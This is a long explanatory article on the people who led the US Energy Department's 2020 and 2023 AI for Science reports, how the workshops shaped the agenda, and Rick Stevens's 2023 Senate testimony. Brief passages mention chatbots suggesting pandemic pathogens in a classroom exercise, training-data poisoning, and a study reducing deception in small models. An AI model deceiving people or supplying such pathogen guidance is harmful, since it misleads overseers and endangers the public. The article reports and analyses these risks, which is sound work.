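# Rick Stevens and the other leaders of the US Energy Department's AI for Science reports

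## Who led the 2020 and 2023 reports

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has published two book-length reports on what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for scientific research. *AI for Science* came out in 2020, after four open workshops in 2019. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* followed in 2023, after another series of workshops in the summer of 2022. In total, eleven managers at the department's national laboratories led the reports. Only Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, helped lead both.

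The organizers used "AI for Science" to mean building models from data and using them, alone or with computer simulation, to advance research. The 2020 report covers 16 areas where this might help, from nuclear physics to the power grid. The 2023 report adds national security and newer techniques, including foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

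### The department and its laboratories

Besides its work on energy policy, DOE funds 17 national laboratories, much of the country's research in the physical sciences, and the nuclear weapons program. Its Office of Science pays for basic research and for large facilities that outside scientists can use. According to ORAU (2019), a university consortium that published the program of the last 2019 workshop, the office oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories. These include Argonne, Oak Ridge (in Tennessee) and Lawrence Berkeley (in California). A separate agency within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

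Contractors run most of these laboratories. The University of California operates Berkeley Lab, UChicago Argonne, LLC manages Argonne, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The leaders of the two reports were therefore employees of contractors, making a case to the department that funds their laboratories. That relationship is relevant to their calls for large new programs, though it does not make their case wrong.

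Several of the leaders were associate laboratory directors, senior managers who each ran one large research area. Argonne National Laboratory's biography *Rick Stevens* (2008) says that Stevens's directorate included an environmental science division, a biosciences division, a mathematics and computer science division, the laboratory's main supercomputing center and two research institutes. A division director, one step down, runs just one of those units.

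Exascale computing means performing at least a billion billion (10^18) operations per second. Reaching that speed was the goal of DOE's previous big computing program, the Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024 and employed over 1,000 people. Its first machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, reached 1,102 petaflops (about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second) in 2022, more than the next four machines in the world ranking combined. Argonne deployed its own exascale machine, Aurora, in 2025, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. Many of the people who planned the AI program had just spent years on the exascale project. Katherine Yelick of Berkeley helped launch it, Doug Kothe of Oak Ridge directed it, and Stevens led Argonne's part.

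### The credits as printed

The two title pages give the following names and titles.

| Report | Credit | Name | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Town Hall Co-Chair | Rick Stevens | Associate Laboratory Director, Argonne |
| 2020 | Town Hall Co-Chair | Jeffrey Nichols | Associate Laboratory Director, Oak Ridge |
| 2020 | Town Hall Co-Chair | Katherine Yelick | Associate Laboratory Director, Lawrence Berkeley |
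| 2020 | Chapter Leads (head of Argonne list) | Valerie Taylor | Director, Mathematics and Computer Science Division |
| 2020 | Chapter Leads (head of Berkeley list) | David Brown | Director, Computational Research Division |
| 2020 | Chapter Leads (head of Oak Ridge list) | Arthur Barney Maccabe | Director, Computer Science and Mathematics Division |
| 2020 | Department of Energy Contact | Barbara Helland | Program Manager |
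| 2023 | Program Committee | Jonathan Carter | Associate Laboratory Director, Lawrence Berkeley |
| 2023 | Program Committee | John Feddema | Program Lead, Sandia |
| 2023 | Program Committee | Doug Kothe | Associate Laboratory Director, Oak Ridge |
| 2023 | Program Committee | Rob Neely | Program Director, Lawrence Livermore |
| 2023 | Program Committee | Jason Pruet | Program Director, Los Alamos |
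| 2023 | Program Committee | Rick Stevens | Associate Laboratory Director, Argonne |
| 2023 | U.S. Department of Energy Contact | Ceren Susut-Bennett | Program Manager |

The organizers called the large open workshops "town halls". Taylor, Brown and Maccabe have no collective title, but each is listed first among a laboratory's chapter leads, ahead of 15 or 16 colleagues. The roles at the last 2019 workshop fit that ranking. The co-chairs summed up the earlier meetings, and these three division directors reported back from the breakout sessions.

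"Leaders" or "organizers" describes these 11 people better than "editors" or "authors." The 2020 title page gives editorial credit to five others: Emily Dietrich and Laura Wolf of Argonne, Carol Pott of Berkeley, and Scott Jones and Elizabeth Rosenthal of Oak Ridge. In 2023 the editorial credit went to Dietrich again and to Charlie Catlett, an Argonne computer scientist who had been one of the chapter leads in 2020. Later papers commonly cite the 2020 report under six names (Stevens, Taylor, Nichols, Maccabe, Yelick and Brown), but its title page credits nobody as an author, and the Department of Energy's public catalogue lists three laboratories and no individuals.

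Both reports carry Argonne numbers, ANL-20/17 and ANL-22/91, and their catalogue records list Argonne as the research organization. Argonne, whose associate director stayed on as a leader from one report to the next, therefore also produced both documents. The Department of Energy and the three host laboratories sponsored the 2020 report, while the department lists the Office of Science and NNSA as sponsors of the 2023 report. The program committee changed to match, with half of its seats going to the weapons laboratories.

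The 2020 report lists Helland as program manager, which understates her position. In October 2019 she was the associate director of the Office of Science in charge of Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the program that funds the laboratories' big computing centers, and she was also leading development of the department's exascale initiative. Before joining DOE, she spent 25 years at Ames Laboratory, where she wrote software to automate the collection of experimental data. The 2023 report lists Susut-Bennett as program manager.

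The overlap between the two lists was mostly in the offices represented. The associate laboratory directors for computing at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge were in the leading group both times. By 2022, Berkeley and Oak Ridge had new people in the job, while Stevens still held it at Argonne. His long tenure probably helps explain why he was in both groups, along with any special attachment to the subject. Taylor also returned in 2023, as one of 39 "key contributors", a rank below the committee.

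### Argonne: Stevens and Taylor

Stevens has worked at Argonne since 1982 and is also a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. He became known for his work in supercomputing. According to UChicago Argonne, LLC's *Rick L. Stevens*, he directed the laboratory's mathematics and computer science division, was chief architect of the National Computational Science Alliance from 1997 to 2001, and from 2000 to 2004 directed TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that linked supercomputers at several sites into one shared system. By May 2008 he was associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, later elected him a fellow for his work on high-performance computing, collaborative environments and tools for large scientific projects, insideHPC (2021) reported.

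Much of his own research, however, is in biology. He and his colleagues built web services, including RAST and ModelSEED, that automate work biologists used to do largely by hand. When a researcher submits a bacterium's DNA sequence, RAST marks the genes and predicts what each one does. ModelSEED then builds a model of the chemical reactions that keep the cell alive. By 2019, tens of thousands of people had used these services to analyze more than 250,000 microbial genomes and samples of mixed microbial DNA. He also leads a data center for research on infectious bacteria and viruses.

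Stevens's other line of work, and the one closest to the reports, is cancer research. By the time of the 2019 workshops, he was leading a project to use deep learning (AI built from many-layered neural networks) and exascale simulation to help choose cancer treatments, and he was taking part in a joint program of DOE and the National Cancer Institute. He had therefore been running AI on scientific data with DOE's machines for some time before he argued that the whole department should do so and took that argument to the Senate in 2023. His current Argonne National Laboratory profile, *Rick L Stevens*, lists two more recent projects. IMPROVE builds a common framework for comparing deep learning models used in cancer research, and LUCID combines experiments with computer models to work out how low doses of radiation contribute to cancer.

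In August 2026 Argonne still listed Stevens as associate laboratory director. He also has a role in the Genesis Mission, a federal program led by DOE that began in November 2025 and aims to speed up research with AI. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a set of slides from a co-leader of the program's data team, lists him as deputy director of the program's technical leadership. The technical director above him is Brian Spears of Livermore, who was a key contributor to the 2023 report. Five of the 17 people on the leadership team are named on the 2023 report's title page: Spears, Stevens, Ana Kupresanin, Earl Lawrence and Siva Rajamanickam.

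Taylor studies why parallel scientific programs run fast or slowly on thousands of processors. She came to Argonne from Texas A&M University, where she headed the computer science department from 2003 to 2011. Before Texas A&M, she taught at Northwestern University for 11 years. In 2019 she directed Argonne's mathematics and computer science division, a job Stevens had once held.

### Oak Ridge: Nichols, Maccabe and Kothe

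Nichols is a theoretical chemist and software developer. He joined Oak Ridge in 2002 to direct its computer science and mathematics division and became associate laboratory director in April 2009. At the time of the 2019 workshops, he oversaw the laboratory's AI and quantum computing initiatives and the center that housed Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Kothe was associate laboratory director by the time of the second report. Gina Tourassi, a chapter lead in 2020, now holds the post. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Keynote Panel Presentation* lists her as moderator of a panel on the Genesis Mission.

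Maccabe ran Nichols's old division from 2009 to 2022. He specializes in system software for very large computers. He was a lead architect of Puma, the stripped-down operating system of ASCI Red, which was the first machine to reach a trillion operations per second and topped the world ranking from June 1997 to June 2000, according to the University of Arizona's *Barney Maccabe*. He moved to Arizona in March 2022 to direct a new institute for data and computation, and left that role in June 2025. The university's College of Information Science appointed him associate dean of research in February 2026, according to the University of Arizona's *Arthur “Barney” Maccabe Appointed Associate Dean of Research* (2026). He now works on managing the large data sets used to train AI models for science.

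Kothe trained as a nuclear engineer and spent about 20 years at Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, he directed a research consortium on nuclear reactor simulation from 2010 to 2015 and later the Exascale Computing Project. He left in 2023, the year the second report appeared, and joined Sandia National Laboratories that June (Sandia, *Douglas Kothe*). He is now Sandia's chief research officer and its associate laboratories director for advanced science and technology.

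### Berkeley: Yelick, Brown and Carter

Yelick works on programming languages, compilers and algorithms for parallel computers. She ran Berkeley Lab's computing area from 2010 through 2019 and had stepped down by the time the 2020 report came out with her old title on it. She then moved into the administration of the University of California, Berkeley, where she had been a professor since 1991, and was vice chancellor for research from 2022 to 2026. The university's regents approved her return to the laboratory on May 5, 2026. Berkeley Lab lists her as its director since July, the highest position any of the 11 leaders has reached.

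Brown is an applied mathematician who develops methods for solving partial differential equations, which are used in most physical simulations. He had directed Berkeley's computational research division since August 2011, after 14 years at Los Alamos and 13 at Livermore. He therefore brought some familiarity with the weapons laboratories to the 2020 group, in which they had no co-chair.

Carter succeeded Yelick on January 27, 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's announcement. He is a computational chemist who worked at IBM before joining the laboratory's supercomputing center in 1996. There he helped buy and install three of the fastest computers of their day. He has recently been testing quantum computers on chemistry problems. Berkeley Lab's leadership list still showed him in the post in September 2026.

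### The weapons laboratories: Neely, Feddema and Pruet

The three committee members from the NNSA laboratories had titles that suggest responsibility for particular programs rather than a whole research area. Neely was a program director at Livermore, Pruet was a program director at Los Alamos, and Feddema was a program lead at Sandia.

Pruet had the most varied career of the three. He had led a computational nuclear physics group at Livermore, headed an intelligence branch that examined foreign weapons programs, and directed NNSA's office of engineering, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jason Pruet*. After the second report he became director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, and he held that title when the laboratory's magazine interviewed him in March 2025 (Dickman (2025), in *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). By June 2026 Don Haynes, a weapons physicist who also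 leads the laboratory's work on the Genesis Mission, headed the office, according to the speaker notes to OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026).

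## What the workshop records show about how the agenda was set

The laboratory leaders chose the workshops' goal, which was a new AI initiative, and the questions each group would answer. Participants supplied most of the scientific ideas. The surviving agendas and slides show this division of labor fairly clearly, and a reader can use them to follow one idea from a breakout room into the published text.

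### The exascale precedent

The format came from three town halls on exascale computing that Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne held in the spring of 2007, with about 450 participants. Stevens was a co-chair then too, with Horst Simon of Berkeley and Thomas Zacharia of Oak Ridge, while Nichols and Kothe helped on the technical side. DOE's computing research program had already proposed a ten-year exascale initiative, and the meetings were meant to collect community input on it, according to the department's subsequent report, *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment*.

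The co-chairs endorsed it strongly. They expected exascale machines to reach the market by about 2022 on existing trends, and thought prompt investment could bring that forward to 2017. Department of Energy slides from 2010 had the first machines arriving in 2018, but Frontier did not arrive until 2022, the year the co-chairs had forecast from existing trends. For that reason, the ten-year forecasts that the same laboratories later made for AI deserve some caution.

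The organizers believed, though, that the 2007 town halls had worked as a way to get a program funded. On September 23, 2019, Nichols addressed the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), a group of outside experts who advise the Office of Science on computing. His slides, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Halls* (2019), include one headed "Why Are We Here?" that traces a path from the 2007 meetings, through more than ten later workshops and the committee's own involvement, to the funded exascale initiative. The next line on the slide reads "Ideas for the next big thing, complementing exascale."

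DOE saw it the same way. The department's computing research office sponsored the October town hall in Washington, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019). In her Department of Energy slides, Helland, who ran that office, described the AI meetings as "modeled after" those of 2007.

Nichols's slide may overstate the town halls' role. *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale*, a set of Department of Energy planning slides from 2010, also dates the effort to the spring of 2007, but it lists hardware and software studies by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, alongside the laboratories' meetings.

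### Four meetings in 2019

| Place | Dates | Breakout groups on the agenda | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | July 22–23 | 17 | 357 |
| Oak Ridge | August 20–21 | 17 | 330 |
| Berkeley | September 11–12 | 33 | 349 |
| Washington | October 22–23 | 15 | 273 |

At each of the first three meetings, participants spent the first day on fields of science and the second on technologies that several fields would need, such as software and data storage. The organizers asked for ideas that looked at least ten years ahead. On the first day at Argonne, each group had only two hours and forty minutes for discussion, including lunch, and then ten minutes to report to everyone else. At Berkeley, which had almost twice as many groups, each report lasted five minutes.

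Nichols's slides also show the outline groups were to follow. For a scientific breakthrough, a group had to name the problem, say why it mattered, explain "what kind of AI is critical and why", and estimate the data, computing and time required. For a technology, the questions included "Why DOE?" These were sensible questions for collecting proposals for a DOE program, but they left no obvious place for a physicist to say that a better detector would help more than AI, or that a university or a company should do the work.

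The organizers did leave some large questions open. On one slide, they asked whether progress would come from "Big Problems, Big Pushes" or from "many thousands of small teams". Groups also picked their own problems. At Berkeley, the cosmology group proposed "Universe: The Movie", a reconstruction of the visible universe's history from the Big Bang onward. AI models would replace some of the slow calculations, but the group still expected to need on the order of 100 exascale-class simulations and ten years of work.

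After the Berkeley meeting, teams condensed the results into six-page draft summaries on 14 topics. According to slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, these drafts were to be "presented, vetted and tweaked" at the Washington meeting, so the report's outline existed before that last meeting began. Washington's 15 breakout groups correspond closely to 15 of the 16 published chapters, and only fusion had no group of its own. Cybersecurity and privacy had shared a group at Berkeley but did not get a chapter.

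The Washington meeting also had a different audience. The agenda, the Department of Energy's *AI for Science Town Hall* (2019), lists speakers including Chris Fall, director of the Office of Science, and officials from the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Stevens moderated a panel of three companies developing AI chips. In the last hour, the three co-chairs presented the "killer applications" themselves.

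*AI for Science Grand Challenges*, by Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, covered biology, DOE's experimental facilities, materials, cosmology, manufacturing and cities. Some of its aims were very ambitious, such as using AI to help deliver new materials about 1,000 times faster, and its manufacturing section envisaged "replicators". It repeated "Universe: The Movie" almost word for word, and a sentence about reconstructing cosmic history later went into the introduction of the 2020 report. The co-chairs therefore decided which examples the officials would hear last, but at least one of those examples came from a breakout group. Their choices did not determine the report's chapters either, since it has none on cities.

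### What the chapter headings drew out

The organizers released their report in February 2020, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020). Nearly all of its chapters have the same five headings, which also go back to 2007. *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* (Simon, Stevens and Zacharia, 2007), a set of slides with the same title as the exascale report, lists eight questions for that year's breakout groups. Five of them became the 2020 headings. A sixth, on investment, returned in the 2023 report, where the headings vary by type of chapter.

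| Question in 2007 | Heading in 2020 | Nearest heading in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the state of the art? | State of the Art | State of the Art |
| What are the major challenges? | Major (Grand) Challenges | Grand Challenges |
| What is feasible in 5–10 years? | Advances in the Next Decade | Advances in the Next Decade |
| How could development go faster? | Accelerating Development | Accelerating Development |
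| What outcomes would follow? | Expected Outcomes | Expected Outcomes |
| What scale of investment would it take? | None | Investment Needed for Achievement |
| What are the major risks? | None | None |
| What and who are missing? | None | None |

A common template is useful when dozens of people write at once. It makes chapters on fusion and soil comparable, and it leads writers to set definite targets. The materials team, for example, thought machine learning could cut the time to discover a new class of battery materials from 14 years to less than five.

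The same headings are poorly suited to setting priorities. A team that has to explain how to accelerate AI in its field has no reason to add that another field should go first or that the money might do more good elsewhere. In the chapter on computing and experimental facilities, for example, the writers warned under "Expected Outcomes" that without DOE's facilities scientists "will struggle to take advantage of the promise of AI". They added that, with funding and cooperation, the department could link its whole complex within ten years. They may well have been right, but the leaders of that breakout group in Washington all came from the three host laboratories, which operate many of those facilities.

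The Department of Energy's 2020 report did include doubts about the quality of the science. Its introduction raises the question of how researchers could tell whether a model had learned a real cause or a chance correlation, and it calls for ways to detect bias in datasets. In their summary, the organizers wrote that AI "will not magically address" the problems they listed. They also said that the report was not a detailed implementation plan.

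### From fields to methods in 2023

The laboratories held three more workshops in 2022, this time with NNSA involved as well. The Department of Energy's 2023 report on them begins with six "AI approaches" and only then turns to fields. The six are:

- surrogate models, which are fast AI approximations of slow simulations;
- foundation models;
- inverse design, which starts from the properties someone wants and works back to a material or structure that has them;
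- the design and control of complex engineered systems, such as reactors and particle accelerators;
- robotics for autonomous discovery;
- AI for programming.

This order changed how much space each part of the department got. The Office of Science's research filled at least six chapters of the 2020 report. In the 2023 report it shares one seven-page chapter, while the chapter on NNSA and its nuclear weapons work runs 11 pages. Two other chapters cover DOE's energy technology offices and the Energy Earthshots, its targets for cheaper clean energy.

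The organizers' technical reason for the new order was that one foundation model can serve many fields, so a method may matter to more people than any single application of it. They also used this point to answer the question Nichols's slides had left open in 2019. They argued that small teams adopting AI on their own would bring only incremental gains, while other countries were investing in far larger efforts. They proposed a series of campaigns, each with hundreds of participants, on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. As evidence, they cited OpenAI's language model GPT-4, whose initial training had taken months on an exascale-sized machine.

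That argument is strong for foundation models, which few research groups could afford to train, but weaker for some of the other approaches. One success in the report is a surrogate model for fusion that runs more than 5,000 times faster than the simulation it imitates, and researchers trained it on supercomputers that the laboratories already had.

The chapters on shared technologies, such as software and hardware, have their own headings. "Why Can't It Be Realized Now?" gave writers a place to name obstacles, which a purely promotional document would probably have left out. "Why Is It Reasonable to Start Now?" presupposes that starting now is reasonable. No heading covered the case for waiting, which was that companies were leading many of the trends the organizers described and DOE might have adopted the results later at lower cost. The organizers replied in the introduction that companies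 follow their markets and often work with data quite unlike DOE's.

### Autonomous laboratories in both reports

In an autonomous, or "self-driving", laboratory, AI chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI uses the results to choose the next experiment. In an example the co-chairs gave in Washington, a laser vaporizes a sample inside a vacuum chamber, and the vapor settles on a surface, where it grows into a new material. Instruments measure the vapor's optical properties, and AI would adjust conditions such as the temperature and the rate of vaporization while the material is still forming.

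The executive summary of the 2020 report says briefly that AI might identify millions of possible materials with useful properties, and that making and testing them on that scale would require robots controlled by AI. The introduction makes similar points when discussing cancer drugs, imaging and manufacturing. The chapters were mostly organized by field, so no team was responsible for working out everything a laboratory with such robots would need.

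By 2023 autonomous laboratories had a chapter of about 12 pages, with its own grand challenges and expected outcomes. The co-chairs had already shown a diagram of an "AI Driven Autonomous Laboratory Cluster" in October 2019, in which shared AI methods and computers served work on subjects including proteins, polymers and energy materials. The idea's place in the report had changed, and an idea with its own chapter is much easier to turn into a budget request than one mentioned in passing under several fields.

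The expected uses had changed as well. The 2023 report lists transforming nuclear weapons design as the first outcome of autonomous discovery, ahead of materials, chemistry and biology. The organizers also warned that the shift to AI, including autonomous discovery, might eliminate many entry-level research jobs. In 2020 the facilities team had presented a system that directs data and computing "without a human in the loop" simply as an achievement.

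### Foundation models and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the summer workshops and while the organizers were still compiling their report. The workshops had already been organized around the six approaches, including foundation models, so ChatGPT did not put foundation models on the agenda, but it did make them seem urgent. In a footnote to the executive summary, the organizers cited the service's growth to 100 million users in the months when the report was taking shape as proof that the proposed research could not wait.

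Risk also became more prominent in the 2023 report. The executive summary cites an April 2023 open letter in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, warned of errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, misuse by "bad actors" and effects on jobs. The introduction adds that someone could corrupt a model by inserting bad data into its training material. In October 2019 the co-chairs showed a slide listing ethics and the safety of AI systems among the aims of federal AI strategy. Neither subject got a chapter in the 2020 report, but ethics shares one with workforce in the 2023 report.

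The organizers used these risks mainly as another argument for the program. They wrote that DOE had the computers and expertise to study such problems, and therefore a responsibility to take the lead. This is a reasonable case for research on AI's failures, but it does not settle which uses the department should avoid or delay. A heading on major risks, like the one among the 2007 questions, might have prompted more discussion of that.

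### Attendance and consensus

The organizers often cited turnout as a sign of support, but their figures for the four meetings of 2019 differ. The 2020 report gives "more than 1,000" scientists and engineers, which is the safer figure, while the ASCAC report, Department of Energy (2020), gives over 1,300. The higher number almost certainly comes from adding up registrations, which counts anyone who went to two meetings twice. The co-chairs' Department of Energy slides from Washington list 1,309 registrations. The combined list in the appendix of the 2020 report has about 1,136 names, including a few repeats (Mihai Anitescu of Argonne appears a second time with his names reversed).

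The numbers for the later workshops are harder to reconcile. The 2023 report gives "well over a thousand" researchers for all seven workshops. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's press release *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI* gives over 1,000 for the 2022 workshops alone. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Stevens put the total for all seven at over 1,300. If he counted each person once, the 2022 workshops would have added fewer than 200 newcomers to the 1,136 participants from 2019. That is possible if most of the 2022 participants had also taken part in 2019, but he may have applied the 2019 figure to the whole series.

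National laboratory staff made up about 69 percent of the names on the 2019 list, and staff from the three host laboratories alone made up 49 percent. This is probably in large part because three of the four meetings took place at those laboratories. About 15 percent of registrants came from universities, 7 percent from companies and 7 percent from federal agencies. Some people on the list were not there as researchers, including communications staff and a reporter from *Science* magazine.

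The report's writing team was narrower still, with 79 of its 85 members working at Argonne, Berkeley or Oak Ridge. In their summary, the organizers cited "overflowing attendance" and the enthusiasm of those present as signs that DOE's scientists were ready to pursue AI. The turnout is decent evidence that many of them were interested, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on a program or would have put it ahead of other spending. This is because people who doubted the idea had little reason to come, and none of the four agendas set aside time to vote on the proposals or rank them.

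## What the organizers told Congress and other audiences

On September 7, 2023, Stevens argued for a large AI program before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. He told the senators that the workshops had produced a consensus about the "enormous opportunity" to speed up discovery, energy technology and national security work with AI, though this was his own reading of the meetings. The organizers had previously sought a program the size of the exascale project, but Stevens now proposed one on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

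The committee was receptive. It had authorized the $1.8 billion exascale program, and its chairman, Joe Manchin, opened the hearing by urging Congress to strengthen existing programs and not duplicate them at other agencies. The other witnesses were David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy; Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Frontier with Oak Ridge; and Anna Puglisi, a Georgetown University specialist on Chinese technology policy. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, none of them argues that companies or another agency should lead.

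### The argument for a national project

In *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), Stevens put AI in the same class as electricity and computers. His firmest evidence came from simulation, where replacing conventional calculations with AI had already brought speedups of 100 times or more in problems such as weather prediction and the electronic structure of molecules. In person, he added that foundation models had become useful to scientists "maybe a decade earlier than we thought."

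He then predicted that AI would make some discoveries ten or more times faster, and said it was "quite possible" that science could make a century of progress in ten years. Faster calculations are not enough to support these forecasts. Researchers still have to run experiments and check results, and he did not estimate how much of their time they spend waiting for calculations.

Stevens next turned to international competition. He argued that whoever leads the world in AI for science will lead it in discovery and have a head start in turning discoveries into products, and he made similar claims about energy and security. He estimated China's public spending on AI at $2 billion to $9 billion a year, rising to as much as $26 billion by 2026, but warned that reliable figures were hard to get. Manchin and Turk repeated the $26 billion forecast without the warning. A lead in AI would plausibly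 bring a lead in science, but a country's scientists could have the best AI even if their government didn't build it.

Stevens raised that objection himself, asking why DOE should not simply use a commercial system such as GPT-4. He thought researchers should use commercial AI "as much as possible" where it was the best tool and the open nature of its use was not a problem. He then gave three reasons for going further:

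- Companies would never train their systems deeply on DOE's data. The department held thousands of times more scientific data, he wrote, than the largest models had been trained on.
- Scientific analysis and the operation of life-critical systems require models with known training data and outputs that people can validate.
- Classified and other sensitive work requires the most powerful models to run inside secure facilities, where they could also control experiments and large simulations.

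He told the senators that DOE was the only agency that could build such systems because it had "all the resources under one roof", meaning its supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and scientists. He expected industry and universities to be partners.

Finally, Stevens addressed the size of the project. He wrote that leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, and concluded that the country needed an effort of "similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". He did not estimate its cost. That number of people supports a smaller project, about the size of the exascale project. The comparison suits the history of the laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, better than it suits AI, because in the 1940s no company was already selling what the government wanted to build.

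Stevens described the goal most boldly when speaking, saying that some people might call it "an artificial general intelligence for science", or perhaps a superintelligence for science. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work, and he did not say what a version limited to science would have to do. He did not use the phrase in his written testimony, which proposed techniques that "push beyond human reasoning and learning capabilities". Congress could not have used either description to judge whether the project had succeeded.

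Stevens told the committee that DOE had no department-wide strategy for making aggressive use of foundation models. A few minutes earlier, Turk had offered the committee a "strategic plan" called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), based on the workshops and the 2023 report.

### Questions about risk

Manchin first asked about a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one hour, students without scientific training had got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. Puglisi cautioned that a lot of biology lies between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm. Stevens treated the episode as a sign of two unsolved research problems.

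Stevens said the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk relied largely on people to judge whether a model was trustworthy. He counted more than 100 large language models in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States, too many to assess by hand. He wanted DOE to use supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the checking.

In his written testimony, Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" for this work that could supply methods to regulators. He also expected the national laboratories to be a primary developer of AI models for science and national security. DOE would then be assessing other developers' models while building its own, and he did not propose separating the two roles. Automated checking has a further weakness, because someone has to establish that the AI doing the checking is reliable.

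The other problem was alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people intend and value. "We don't know how to do it," Stevens said, and he included companies, laboratories and universities in that "we." In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models. This is progress on known faults but does not solve alignment in general.

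Stevens's admission that nobody knew how to make such systems dependable is in tension with his main request, which was for the most powerful scientific AI in the world. He proposed putting safety research inside the program, and he told Manchin that the technology could not be undone anyway. That is a fair argument for funding the research, but Congress cannot tell from it how much of the research should come before the more powerful systems.

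Stevens became more guarded during the hearing about watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI-generated material so that software can detect it. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about disinformation after the Maui wildfires, he recommended enforcing watermarks on AI output and adding them to official news. Senator Angus King later asked whether Congress could require platforms to label AI material. Stevens said the technology existed but called the approach flawed, because hundreds or thousands of developers, many of them outside the reach of US law, would eventually produce such systems. A false video without a watermark might then pass as real. He thought genuine recordings would need to be authenticated at their source, which would show where a recording came from but not whether its contents were true.

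Several senators were more worried about Chinese espionage at the laboratories. Stevens defended the existing background checks and warned against excluding foreign students, who by his figure made up over 60 percent of computer science graduate students in the country. He said the workforce needed for advanced AI "will not function" without them.

### The case for government-built models after 2023

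Three years of progress at AI companies have tested some of Stevens's reasons more than others. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, but OpenAI's agents produced the proof, and a computer has checked it.

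Stevens had written that scientists needed systems that "deeply understand" scientific reasoning. A company has now produced one that can reason through a problem at the highest level of mathematics, and DOE did not have to build it. This supports his claim that AI would transform science but weakens part of his case for building it at DOE.

Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a proof needs no measurements and a computer can verify it line by line, whatever data the model was trained on. Neither is true of a new alloy or a fusion experiment. The proof also has no bearing on classified work, since the quality of a company's model does not make it safe to send weapons data to the company's servers.

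Stevens predicted that companies would *never* train deeply on DOE's data, but that always depended partly on DOE, which decides who may use much of it. The department has since begun to supply some of that data. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science, whose trained parameters other people can download and run. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the company Arcee AI. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will lead development, and scientists at the laboratories will supply reviewed material.

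The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training that model on reconstructed research projects, including old Fortran code, conflicting logs, partial results and failures. Much of this material never reaches a journal or a public website, so a company would have trouble getting it elsewhere. This is a better argument about data than the one Stevens gave the Senate, which stressed volume, because a language model may learn very little from a large archive of detector readings.

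The same page gives the laboratories' current answer to why they should not just rent commercial AI. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, adapt it to a specialized field and keep one version for years. A scientist who wants to repeat a 2026 analysis in 2031 cannot do so if the supplier has withdrawn the model. These are good reasons for DOE to control some of its models, but weaker reasons to build them from scratch. The arrangement with Arcee reflects that difference.

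Trust is the hardest of the three reasons to assess. Open weights let a laboratory test a model as much as it likes, but they do not show what data the developer trained it on, so the department is asking contributors for transparent records of training data. It also acknowledges that institutions will still need audits, restricted permissions and human review. Government ownership would not remove those needs.

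The laboratories have also had to adjust their claim that their resources are unique. They often took five years or more to develop a supercomputer suitable for AI research, while Amazon, Microsoft and xAI installed large systems in months, according to a November 2025 *New York Times* article excerpted in Telecom Live's *To meld AI with supercomputers*. Stevens, who had pushed for AI in scientific computing for years, saw the companies pull ahead.

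DOE responded by working with the companies. In October 2025 it announced nine supercomputers at three laboratories, all in partnership with technology companies (Zhang 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). Nvidia, AMD and Oracle were to pay some of the costs, according to Ben's Bites' *The US DOE accelerates its approach to equipping national labs*. A year later, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's industry consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI, and contributions from Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). These contributions speed up the work, but credits for a company's own products may also make the laboratories more dependent on that company.

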